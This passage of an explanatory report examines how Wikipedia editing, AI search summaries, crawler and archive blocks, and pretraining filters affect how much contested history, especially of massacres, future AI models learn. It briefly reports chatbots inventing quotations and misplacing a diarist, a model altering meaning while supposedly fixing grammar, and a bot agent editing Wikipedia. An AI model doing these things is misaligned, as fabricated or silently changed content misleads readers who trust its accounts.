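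The citation studies also concern scholars, who have to list their sources and defend them to reviewers. Most people who ask a chatbot about a massacre never publish a list of what they read. To find out whether chatbots narrow people's reading, researchers would need records of people's questions, the answers they received and the links they opened. AI summaries above search results make it harder still to compare chatbots with search engines, because the same screen now shows both a generated answer and a ranked list.

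## Does Wikipedia break the loop or feed it?

Wikipedia probably slows the loop more than it feeds it, because people still write most of its text and the English and German editions now ban most model-written text. AI summaries have taken some of its readers, but there is little sign so far that this has reduced editing. Human editing doesn't guarantee a full record, though, because a few persistent volunteers can also narrow the account of an event.

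### Why one encyclopedia counts for so much

*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that Wikipedia was one of the five datasets OpenAI used to train GPT-3. OpenAI also gave it extra weight. Wikipedia made up about 0.6 per cent of the text OpenAI collected but 3 per cent of the text it used in training, and a typical article went through training about three times. Most of the general web pages in the collection didn't go through once. An omission in a Wikipedia article can therefore affect a model more than the same omission on an ordinary page.

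How Wikipedia covers a contested past depends largely on its rules. Editors must rely on published sources, may not add their own research, and must give each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. For a well-studied massacre, the rule on proportion prevents a government's denial from getting the same space as historians' findings. But the rules also exclude unpublished testimony. A survivor of the massacre in Liubar could not add what they saw unless a book, newspaper or archive had published it first.

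Editors also need to check the sources. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reports that some newspapers now limit what the Internet Archive can copy, because they fear that AI companies will take their articles from it. Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million news articles preserved there. If the only online copy of a report on a killing disappears, the sentence citing it will be easier for an editor to delete.

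### How disputed articles settle

Anyone can change most Wikipedia articles, and anyone else can undo the change. When editors repeatedly undo one another's work, Wikipedians call it an edit war. On English Wikipedia, an editor may not undo other people's changes to a page more than three times in 24 hours. Editors are then supposed to discuss sources and wording on the article's talk page.

If editors still disagree, they can ask others to comment, and a volunteer sums up the result, but this doesn't always settle the matter. An analysis of 7,316 such requests, cited by Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026), suggests that many achieve less than they could because editors lack the confidence to close them and act on the outcome.

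Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of Conflicts in Wikipedia*, used a score for how contested an article is:

M = E × Σ min(Nᵢ, Nⱼ)

The sum covers each pair of editors who have undone each other's changes, and Nᵢ and Nⱼ are their edit counts on the article. E is the number of editors involved in such pairs. Each pair adds the smaller of its two counts, so a pair that includes a vandal with two edits adds at most 2, while a fight between regulars with 150 and 200 edits adds 150. The sum leaves out the highest-scoring pair so that a single personal feud does not make an article look controversial.

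They found three patterns of conflict. In some articles, the conflict died down as editors reached a consensus. In others, quiet periods alternated with new fights, and in a few the fighting never stopped. A small number of editors did most of the fighting.

An editing dispute over a Wikipedia article can end because one side has better sources or because the other side gives up. A training corpus contains whichever version was in place when the developer copied the article.

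Each language edition has its own editors and settles its own disputes. In *Neutral or National Point of View?* (2012), Rogers and Sendijarevic compared articles on Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys in July 1995. The Dutch title called the event a "fall", the Serbian title a "massacre" and the Bosnian title a "genocide". The Dutch title is an example of softening by human editors, because "fall" describes the capture of the town and leaves out the killing.

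Separate editions partly protect the record, because a detail missing from one may survive in another. A model trained on both could still learn it, but the comparison of Baidu Baike with Chinese Wikipedia suggests that the language or script of a question affects which account a user gets.

Separation also lets a small group take over an edition. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, published an investigation which concluded that a group of nationalist administrators had controlled the Croatian edition for about a decade. Among other things, they had played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War.

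### Holocaust history in Poland

The best-known charge of this kind concerns English Wikipedia, which has far more editors. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023), the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein argued that a small group of editors had spent years promoting a Polish nationalist account of the Holocaust. They examined 25 articles and nearly 300 discussion and dispute pages, and interviewed editors.

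According to Grabowski and Klein, the articles played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how many Poles rescued Jews, and overstated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis and the Soviets. They argued that the group succeeded through persistence and skilful use of the rules, as opponents tired of arguing over every source. Wikipedia's administrators mostly judge how editors behave, not whether their history is right, so a polite editor could outlast an angry one who had better sources.

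Editors named in the article denied working together to distort history. They said that Grabowski and Klein had quoted discussions selectively and relied too much on the claims of an editor whom Wikipedia had banned for harassment. They also argued that some of the errors were ordinary mistakes or had already been corrected.

Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers that handles the most serious disputes, opened a case soon after the article appeared. In May 2023 it banned some editors from the topic for their conduct but did not rule on the history. Klein considered the response inadequate.

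Grabowski and Klein chose their 25 articles because of the dispute, so their work can't show how common such distortion is across Wikipedia. But it does give good reason to doubt that human editing is a neutral standard for judging models. Organised editors can make a contested detail rarer in human writing without help from AI.

One advantage of Wikipedia is that outsiders can trace how an article changed. The site keeps earlier versions of its articles and the username or IP address behind each edit, so Grabowski and Klein could see who had removed a passage and what reason that editor gave. Someone who gets a softened answer from a chatbot has no comparable record to examine.

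### How many readers have AI summaries taken?

Wikipedia depends on volunteers. In *Wikipedia at 25*, Henner (2026), a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation's board, writes that regular contributors usually start as readers who notice an error or a gap and click "edit". Henner adds that readers also donate money and give editors a sense that their work matters. If AI answers keep readers away, fewer people may write and defend articles on contested events.

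*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) provides the best estimate of the first step. Google made AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, standard for US users in May 2024 and began doing so in the European Union in early 2025. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions are mostly in Europe.

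The researchers used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. They matched about half a million English articles with their German versions and slightly more with their French versions. They counted monthly visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024.

| Edition | Average monthly search visits per article, December to April | Same, May to December | Change |
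|---|---|---|---|
| English (articles matched with German) | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |
| English (articles matched with French) | 4,305 | 3,625 | −15.8% |
| French | 578 | 511 | −11.5% |

Traffic fell in the English, German and French editions, so AI Overviews can't explain the whole drop in English. English articles kept 84.3 per cent of their earlier visits and German ones kept 89.2 per cent, so English lost about 5.5 per cent relative to German (84.3 / 89.2 = 0.945). Relative to French, it lost 4.8 per cent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that English Wikipedia lost about 100 million search visits a month.

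The effect on people who saw the summaries was probably larger. If all the lost visits were from the United States, the loss there would be roughly 13 per cent, and that figure would still include searches for which Google showed no summary. The estimate also leaves out visits to other articles that people would have reached through links in the first one.

The result depends on the assumption that the editions would have followed similar trends if Google had not launched the summaries. The researchers found no significant sign that the English edition was already losing ground before May 2024. However, the result would become uncertain if the editions had diverged for other reasons by more than about 40 per cent of the largest change seen before the launch. A comparison with the Japanese edition gave a much larger loss of 16.5 per cent, which the researchers treat only as support for the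 direction of the effect.

The research on lost visits to Wikipedia did not measure edits or separate historical articles from others. Those visits may also have been the least likely to produce new editors. Someone who wants only the date of a battle can get it from a summary, while someone who doubts the official account has more reason to open the article.

### When the audience for Chinese Wikipedia shrank

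The strongest evidence that a smaller audience discourages writers comes from China. In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia on the mainland. Contributors in places such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore could still edit the Chinese edition, but they lost most of their potential readers. Zhang and Zhu (2011) studied these contributors in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*.

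Zhang and Zhu found that contributions by people outside the block fell by 42.8 per cent on average. A standard economic argument predicts the opposite. When many people share the work on something free to all, each can leave it to the others, so a smaller group should give each member more reason to contribute.

They concluded that contributors had been writing partly for social rewards, which shrink with the audience. The more contributors seemed to value contact with others, the more they cut back, which supports this explanation.

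The experiment is persuasive because the government's decision to impose the block was unrelated to how much an editor in Taipei wanted to write. But the block removed fellow editors as well as readers, almost overnight. AI Overviews reduced search visits to English Wikipedia by about 5 per cent and didn't prevent anyone from editing. Many editors may not have noticed, so a fall in contributions anywhere near 43 per cent would be surprising.

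### What happened to editing after ChatGPT

Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, looked for a direct effect of ChatGPT on editing. They asked GPT-3.5 to write an encyclopedia article for each of a set of popular Wikipedia titles and measured how closely its meaning matched the real article. If ChatGPT was replacing Wikipedia, the articles it could imitate well should have lost more readers and editors than the rest.

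The main comparison covered articles in their first six months. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the easily imitated articles had about 29,000 fewer monthly views than expected from the trend in the other articles. They also had about seven fewer edits a month, but that result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. There was no clear effect on edits to articles older than ten months.

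The paper's summary describes a greater "decline" in editing and viewing, but its graphs show that activity on the easily imitated articles hardly changed while the others gained views and edits. Because the comparison follows new articles, it mostly covers different articles before and after the launch, so a change in the subjects people were writing about could have produced some of the gap.

The study provides little evidence about established history articles. Lyu and colleagues used only articles created since January 2020, and most articles on major wars and massacres are older than that. They also warn that editors may react more slowly than readers, and their data end a year after ChatGPT's launch.

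Reeves and colleagues studied a longer period, using English Wikipedia's edit records from 2001 to July 2025. They compared edits to articles with edits to the pages where volunteers discuss articles, talk to one another and set policy. These pages matter for contested history because editors use them to decide which sources count as reliable and how to name an event.

After ChatGPT's launch, edits to policy pages fell by 22 per cent relative to article edits, and edits to policy discussions by 25 per cent. Edits to article talk pages rose by about 11 per cent. The later trends did not clearly change in any of these groups. The analysis used the same underlying trend for every kind of page, so the drop in policy work may partly reflect a decline that began years earlier.

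This study can't show whether ChatGPT reduced article editing, because it used article edits as the baseline. Its exact figures also need caution, because it reports 18.2 billion edits in total, whereas Wikipedia's own count was about 1.3 billion in 2025.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Wikipedia was attracting fewer new contributors long before people could ask a chatbot about history. Reeves and colleagues found that editing peaked around 2007 and that the number of new editors has fallen over time. Henner reports that new registrations across Wikimedia's projects fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, a drop of 36 per cent. They rose briefly during the pandemic but were falling again by 2022.

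Henner blames a wider change in habits, as younger people scroll through short content instead of reading articles, and thinks AI is speeding up the decline rather than causing it. Although registrations fell, the total number of edits rose by 37 per cent over the same period because existing contributors were doing more.

This concentration could be a greater risk to contested history than might be expected from the total number of edits. Reeves and colleagues found that the most active 1 per cent of editors now do a larger share of the work on most kinds of page. The share of active editors who take part in policy discussions fell from a peak of 7 per cent to 0.8 per cent in June 2025. If only three people watch an article on a disputed massacre and two leave, the third can settle its wording alone.

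Although fewer editors help to set Wikipedia's general rules, participation in article talk pages has held up better, at 9.2 per cent of active editors compared with a peak of 9.7 per cent.

### How much of Wikipedia do models write?

Wikipedia appears to contain a much smaller share of model-written text than the wider web. Huang and colleagues estimated the share from words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "additionally". They had GPT-4o-mini revise old articles to see which words became more common, then looked for the same shift in real articles. They estimated that the influence of models was about 1 per cent in some subject categories by the start of 2025.

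Their categories included physics, art and sport but not history, and the estimate varied with the choice of words. New articles contain more AI text. Researchers at Princeton University found that people had used AI to create about 5 per cent of 3,000 English articles added in August 2024. Some of the articles created with AI promoted businesses or political interests.

At that level, thinning would be slight. If models write 5 per cent of the pages and drop half the mentions of a contested detail, the detail would still appear at about 97 per cent of its original rate, according to the formula for repeated training. The figure would be lower if human editors also took their facts from chatbots.

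### The German and English bans

Volunteers on the German edition voted in February 2026 to ban text that language models had written or edited. The vote was 208 to 108, according to Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026). That is 65.8 per cent in favour, just short of the two-thirds majority that some opponents thought such a large change should require.

The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports that the ban covers discussion pages as well as articles, and that administrators can permanently block repeat offenders. Editors may still use AI to correct spelling and grammar, to translate articles from other editions if they check the whole translation, and to find material that they then assess themselves. They may not cite outside text that is recognisably AI-generated.

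On 24 November 2025, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline that barred editors only from using models to create new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). On 20 March 2026, editors extended the ban to using models to add or rewrite text in existing articles, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. Editors may still use models to copy-edit their own writing and to translate.

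Quartz reports that the English vote was 40 to 2. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) likewise describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. English Wikipedia decides such questions by weighing arguments as well as counting supporters, so the exact tally matters less than it did in the German vote.

| | German Wikipedia | English Wikipedia |
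|---|---|---|
| Adopted | February 2026 | March 2026 |
| Reported vote | 208 to 108 | 40 to 2 |
| Main ban | Model-written or model-edited text in articles and discussions | Using models to generate or rewrite article content |
| Language corrections | Spelling and grammar only | Copy-editing of an editor's own text, if the model adds no content |
| Translation | Allowed after a full check | Allowed into English for editors who know the source language well enough |

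These rules are harder to enforce than to agree on. One German voter called the proposal well intentioned but unenforceable without a way to detect AI text, and under the policy, administrators should not block anyone if there is doubt. English Wikipedia lets administrators delete an AI-generated article without the usual discussion, but only if the evidence is clear. An article that still contains a chatbot's greeting or cites books that don't exist is easy to identify, but a fluent paragraph with real references is much harder.

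AI agents add to the problem because they can edit all day without a person typing. In March 2026, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several English articles and changed others. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the English guideline, told Adair that an agent could cause much more disruption than a human editor. Wikipedia has since added more automatic checks, including one introduced in September 2026 that warns editors when they paste text carrying hidden data from a major chatbot.

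The exceptions leave some room for softening. In an essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, a model reversed a student's comparison while supposedly correcting grammar. A similar edit to an article about a massacre would break English Wikipedia's rule if it changed the meaning, but the editor would have to notice the change. Editors may also use a chatbot for research, so an editor could write every word and still omit whatever the chatbot omitted.

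Under the translation exception, a checked translation might give readers of a small edition their first detailed account of an atrocity in their own language. It might also carry over the foreign edition's choice of facts and discourage people from writing a local account. Wikimedia Deutschland points to work that models can't take over, such as finding objects buried in archives and photographing poorly documented places. The bans protect the value of this work, but they don't increase the number of people doing it.

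### Grokipedia and the assumption of softening

Elon Musk's company xAI launched an alternative encyclopedia, Grokipedia, in October 2025. A language model writes its articles, which numbered roughly 800,000 at launch, according to The Decoder. Comparisons have found that these articles are not briefer, blander versions of Wikipedia's, as we would expect them to be if models always shortened and softened what they wrote.

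Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What Did Elon Change?*, collected nearly all of Grokipedia and compared it with English Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles were much longer on average, although many drew heavily on Wikipedia's text. Articles on controversial topics and elected politicians differed more from their Wikipedia versions than other articles did. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, and it linked dozens of times to sites such as the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront.

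In a random sample, the model's rewriting was concentrated in Wikipedia's best articles, especially biographies and articles on politics, society and history. Other researchers have found more moralised language (words that praise or condemn) in Grokipedia. Unlike softening, such language assigns blame or credit, sometimes more firmly than the evidence allows.

Models therefore don't all push accounts of the past in the same direction. A developer's instructions, choice of sources and post-training can make a model cautious or opinionated. This variation weakens the simple version of the loop, in which every model drops the same facts and each generation's accounts contain less. But it doesn't make the record safer, because a long article can still omit the main facts or surround them with poor information.

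Greater length also doesn't prove that Grokipedia preserves more detail. Researchers could test this by choosing a set of atrocities and checking whether each encyclopedia gives the date, place, death toll and perpetrators, and whether its sources support those details.

Grokipedia's effect on later models depends partly on how developers clean their data. Software that removes duplicates would probably delete many articles that closely copy Wikipedia and keep those the model rewrote. Since controversial articles differ most from Wikipedia, they could make up a larger share of the Grokipedia text in a training corpus than on the site.

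## What else decides how much contested history future models see?

Crawler restrictions, filters and gaps in digitisation probably have more effect than chatbots' omissions on what future models learn about contested history. They change a training corpus directly, whereas an omission in a chat matters only if it influences what someone publishes and a developer then collects that text. Book scanning and licensing deals add material, but mainly for companies that can pay for them.

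### Who keeps AI crawlers out

Website owners can use a public file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file in 2025 tests. Other crawlers don't always comply. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a system of consent and payment, cites a case in which the AI search company Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler.

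Restrictions on crawlers spread quickly after OpenAI announced in August 2023 that site owners could block its training crawler, GPTBot. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three public training corpora. The share of text in these corpora that came from sites fully blocking at least one major AI or archiving crawler rose from about 1 per cent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose in a year from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, and among news sites in that group, from 3 to nearly 45 per cent.

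No single developer lost that much, because the audit counted a site as restricted if it blocked any one of the organisations. In one corpus, sites that blocked OpenAI supplied 25.9 per cent of the text from the largest sources, while sites that blocked Meta supplied 4.1 per cent.

Newer surveys show that blocking is common on reputable news sites but rare on ordinary sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites and 3,668 news outlets. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared reputable news sites with misinformation sites. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) covered 3.4 million sites with Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian or German addresses.

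| Survey | Sites | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawenda, October 2026 | Ordinary sites in five countries | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.7–3.8% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | Top million sites | Full block on GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | News outlets rated high for factual reporting | Block on GPTBot | 55.4% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | News outlets rated low for factual reporting | Block on GPTBot | 3.7% |
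| *Is Misinformation More Open?*, May 2025 | Reputable news sites | Block on at least one AI crawler | 60.0% |
| *Is Misinformation More Open?*, May 2025 | Misinformation sites | Block on at least one AI crawler | 9.1% |

Lawenda's figures are probably a little low because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which left out many sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of Slovak addresses, 4.3 per cent of working sites opted out.

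Many website owners did not choose to opt out themselves. Default settings at web platforms and hosting companies produced 78 per cent of the Czech opt-outs and 71 per cent of the Slovak ones. A local museum could therefore drop out of future corpora because its web host changed a setting its staff had never seen.

The effect of blocking on training text is harder to measure. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that outlets rated high for factual reporting supplied 0.46 per cent of the text in a 2020 release of the FineWeb corpus, but 0.26 per cent in a 2025 release. This fits the shift from independent to government-controlled state media that Li and colleagues found in FineWeb, but comparing the two releases can't prove that blocking caused the fall.

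The general quality of the corpus didn't decline. The share of FineWeb text that scored well for educational value rose from an average of 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent afterwards. Developers also still have copies of pages that sites have since blocked. More than a fifth of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb's educational subset came from pages that now block Common Crawl. Blocking therefore mostly threatens new writing, such as reports on a recently opened archive or mass grave.

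Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 new pages discuss a massacre, 30 of them on reputable news sites and 70 on ordinary ones. If 55 per cent of the news sites and 4 per cent of the others block a developer's crawler, the developer's corpus will miss about 19 of the 100 pages. The formula for repeated training gives a similar loss, about 21 per cent of a contested detail's coverage, if 35 per cent of pages derive from models that drop the detail half the time. But blocking takes effect in a single crawl, and most of the pages it removes are from reputable news sites.

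### When publishers block archives as well

Blocking a training crawler leaves a page online, but a page can disappear for good if no archive has copied it. The Internet Archive runs the Wayback Machine, a public collection of dated copies of web pages. The Archive's 2026 help page on the dispute with publishers cites a Pew study in which 38 per cent of web pages from 2013 were inaccessible a decade later. By the Archive's own analysis, the Wayback Machine has saved roughly 15 per cent of vanished pages.

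Some news publishers now limit what the Internet Archive can save. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) counted 382 news sites that restricted at least one of the Archive's crawlers in May 2026, up from 241 in January. Part of the rise is because the May count included more crawler names and more sites. Of the 382 sites, 342 were local, which matters because a local paper may have published the only detailed report of a killing.

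The *New York Times* said it blocked the Internet Archive because the Wayback Machine gives AI companies and others unauthorised access to its articles (Engadget, *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*). No publisher has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company took its articles this way. The blocks may therefore weaken the record for historians more than they keep text from AI developers.

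The closure of Salon, an American online magazine, shows why independent copies matter. Salon announced its closure on 5 November 2026 after 31 years, and by late November it was unclear how long its website would stay up. According to *Salon's closure and its 250,000 articles in the Wayback Machine* (2026), readers can still find more than 250,000 of its articles through the Internet Archive.

### How filters delete accounts of atrocities

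After collecting pages, developers delete those that their filters rate as toxic, low-quality or dangerous. The simplest filters look for words on a list and ignore the context. They work especially badly on old documents because usage changes. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes a set of historical newspapers in which the word "bitch" always meant a female dog or another animal.

A classifier that takes context into account may still confuse a description of violence with approval of it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by separating "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" ones, which discuss it neutrally. Their examples of topical pages include an encyclopedia's history of riots and protests in the United States.

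Their classifier was still right only 59 per cent of the time when it labelled a page toxic for hate or violence. Most of its false alarms were pages that reported an incident without endorsing it, as a good account of a massacre would. The test labels came from another model and the test set contained unusually few harmless pages, so the error rate in a real corpus could differ.

Mendu and colleagues found that toxic pages made up 2.1 to 4.1 per cent of the corpora they examined, and topical pages 3.4 to 10.6 per cent. A filter that can't tell the two apart may delete more legitimate topical pages than toxic ones.

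In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared four pretraining filters with human judgement. Two annotators would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences that the filters flagged. One they would have kept described how badly audiences in the early 1970s received a Black woman who sang about sex. The researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure for all flagged text could be lower. They studied mentions of gender and regional origin, not historical events.

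Quality filters often discard pages that look too different from approved sources. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) describes one such filter, a classifier that researchers built in 2020 from samples of Wikipedia, books and other web text. A filter like this could discard a volunteer's history of a village massacre, or an old newspaper full of scanning errors, because of the text's style.

Developers also remove text that could help someone build a weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) used a list of biological terms to find documents related to dangerous pathogens. The list alone flagged 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A history of the Japanese army's wartime germ experiments on prisoners could easily contain enough of these terms to be flagged, although the researchers did not test historical writing.

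Lists can also catch documents on subjects their designers never had in mind. Tice and colleagues built a list to remove discussion of dangerous AI, and it also caught many documents on military and government topics. They had designed it to catch every relevant example in their test set while removing less than a tenth of the training data.

### A diary that no crawler can reach

Crawlers and filters can only affect digital text. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (2026), the historian Jordan Sand describes the diary of Setsuko S., a 16-year-old Japanese girl who in 1944 was attending school in the countryside and working in an aeroplane factory. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and it is not available online.

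Sand uses one entry to teach students how information reached Japanese civilians. On 20 August 1944, Setsuko wrote about a Japanese newspaper's version of an American report on civilian suicides during the Battle of Saipan. She had not witnessed the battle, but her entry is valuable because it shows how a reader at home absorbed the story and made it more dramatic.

Sand asked three chatbots what the diary said about Saipan. Gemini described Setsuko as a typist working on the island and attributed to her a line from an unidentified soldier's diary. ChatGPT invented quotations. DeepSeek gave the best answer, replying that it knew of no public records of the diary.

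Sand thinks the false accounts placed Setsuko in the battle because most English writing that connects Japan with Saipan concerns the fighting. If so, a common story took the place of a rare source. A student who published Gemini's answer would add a false account to the web, which would still lack the real diary.

This was one question put to three chatbots, so it can't establish an error rate. It does show a gap that refusals didn't cause and that a more permissive model could not fill. Scanning the book would make it available, but the family may not want that. Sand was somewhat relieved that the chatbots appeared not to have acquired the classroom translation.

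### What is adding to the record

Scanning books gives AI developers access to specialist history that was never on the open web and that no robots.txt file covers. In *How Do We Talk about LLMs?* (2026), the historian Jim Clifford writes that Anthropic bought hundreds of thousands of books, scanned them and destroyed the paper copies. But the scans are in a private collection, so readers and other developers can't use them.

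Licensing has a similar effect. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, among others, allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked its competitors'. How much a model learns from these newspapers therefore depends partly on which company built it.

Someone has to photograph letters, court files and registers first, but software that reads handwriting can then turn the images into text that people can search and crawlers can collect. Machine translation can make that text available in other languages. Both are much cheaper than paying specialists to do all the work, but if the software misreads a name, later searches can miss that person, and a quality filter may reject a clumsy transcription.

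Other projects, such as Talkie, train models only on text from before a set date. If that date is before chatbots existed, the pretraining corpus can't contain their refusals or softened accounts, although a modern model could still influence post-training. Researchers could compare such a model's account of a colonial massacre with a current model's to see which details were already rare in older writing. However, the model trained on older text would lack later research and would reflect the prejudices of whoever published at the time.

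Clifford's experience suggests that leading models now contain a great deal of specialist historical knowledge. Clifford was working on the Colonial Office Lists and struggling to follow officials from one British colony to another. Claude Fable immediately suggested using the short biographies at the back of the later volumes, which Clifford had never noticed. The model could have learned about the biographies from another source, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic trained it on those volumes.

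Clifford also asked several models how increasing violence on cotton plantations had helped to modernise the American economy. Most, including Gemini Pro 3.1, presented one historian's argument as settled. Claude Fable 5.1 questioned the premise, named the book it came from and explained other scholars' objections.

The model did less well on Clifford's own research. When asked why a labour group won the 1898 election in West Ham, near London, it gave the standard explanation based on trade unions and strikes. It missed Clifford's central argument about a water shortage caused by drought, and wrongly suggested that flooding might have played a part. Once Clifford gave it the book, the model summarised the argument within minutes and raised an objection that no reviewer had made.

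These examples come from one historian, but they show a weakness that more training text may not fix. A model can reproduce the standard account of an event and omit the specialist study that challenges it. Clifford could not tell whether the book was missing from the training corpus or the model had failed to recall it.

### Remedies and the links they would interrupt

Most of the available remedies would act on only one or two of the loop's four links: omission, publication, inheritance and growth with repetition.

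| Remedy | Link it would interrupt | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep dated copies of human-written text | Growth with repetition | Storage and publishers' permission | Small training experiments support it |
| Store originals beside rewritten versions | Inheritance | Storage and careful handling of harmful text | No test of historical detail |
| Link answers to primary sources | Omission and publication | Digitisation and access rights | Supplying a source can improve an answer; effect on published writing unknown |
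| Label synthetic text | Inheritance | Cooperation from software makers | Not tested against thinning |
| Publish refusal data | Omission | Staff time and protection of users' privacy | Outside monitoring works; effect on refusals unknown |
| Audit coverage by event | Inheritance, by revealing losses | Historians' time and access to corpora | Researchers have tested only parts of it |

Dated copies have the strongest support, because experiments show that retaining human text limits model collapse. A page archived before November 2022 can't contain anything written by ChatGPT, so a developer can use it without relying on an AI-text detector. The main obstacle is permission. *terms.txt* points out that more than a third of identifiable crawler requests come from bots that serve several purposes, so a site that blocks them to refuse training may also disappear from search tools. Separate permissions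 for training, search and archiving would let a newspaper refuse training and still be searchable and archived.

If developers kept originals alongside rewrites, they could check what the rewriting model removed without having to train on every original. For example, an engineer could compare the names, dates and places in a stored graphic page with those in its rewrite. Keeping and checking originals costs little compared with training a model, but it can't help if a filter has already deleted them.

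Adding a second check to filters is practical. In the final stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues had a classifier review the documents that their word list flagged. Removals fell from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent of documents, and the filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power for training. A similar check could rescue accounts of atrocities, but its classifier would need to recognise reporting better than Mendu and colleagues' did.

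Links to sources can help even when a model never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing biological knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, and Clifford's book had the same effect on Claude Fable. But Press Gazette, a trade publication, reports that 71 per cent of almost 100 leading British and American news sites also block crawlers that fetch pages for live answers. Links also can't help when a source, such as a diary, isn't online.

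Labels on synthetic text would let developers exclude it or give it less weight. Lawenda's results suggest the labels would have to be automatic. Opt-outs that platforms switched on by default reached 60 to 95 per cent of those platforms' sites, while opt-outs that owners had to switch on reached at most 2.1 per cent. Even automatic labels would miss an article that a person wrote from a chatbot's answer, and anyone who copied labelled text elsewhere could omit the label.

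Publishing refusal data would show which subjects a model avoids. Dai and colleagues have shown that outsiders can track refusals over time, but developers could report on real questions from users. Refusal counts alone could mislead readers, as they would have for Alibaba's Qwen image-reading models, so a useful report would also include a sample of complete answers for historians to check.

Historians and developers could check for thinning directly by auditing training corpora event by event. Historians would choose several hundred events and list basic facts about each, such as date, place, death toll and perpetrators. Developers would then count how many independent pages in each new corpus contained those facts, before and after filtering. Ortu and colleagues have tested models' answers on a fixed set of events, but researchers have yet to track such a set through successive corpora.

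If coverage fell, the audit could help identify the cause. A drop before filtering would suggest crawler blocks or vanished pages, while a drop afterwards would suggest the filters. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti propose that developers adjust how they sample text to compensate for uneven blocking. That could give more weight to the few detailed accounts of a massacre that remain in a corpus, but a developer would still need new sources to recover facts that none of those accounts contain.
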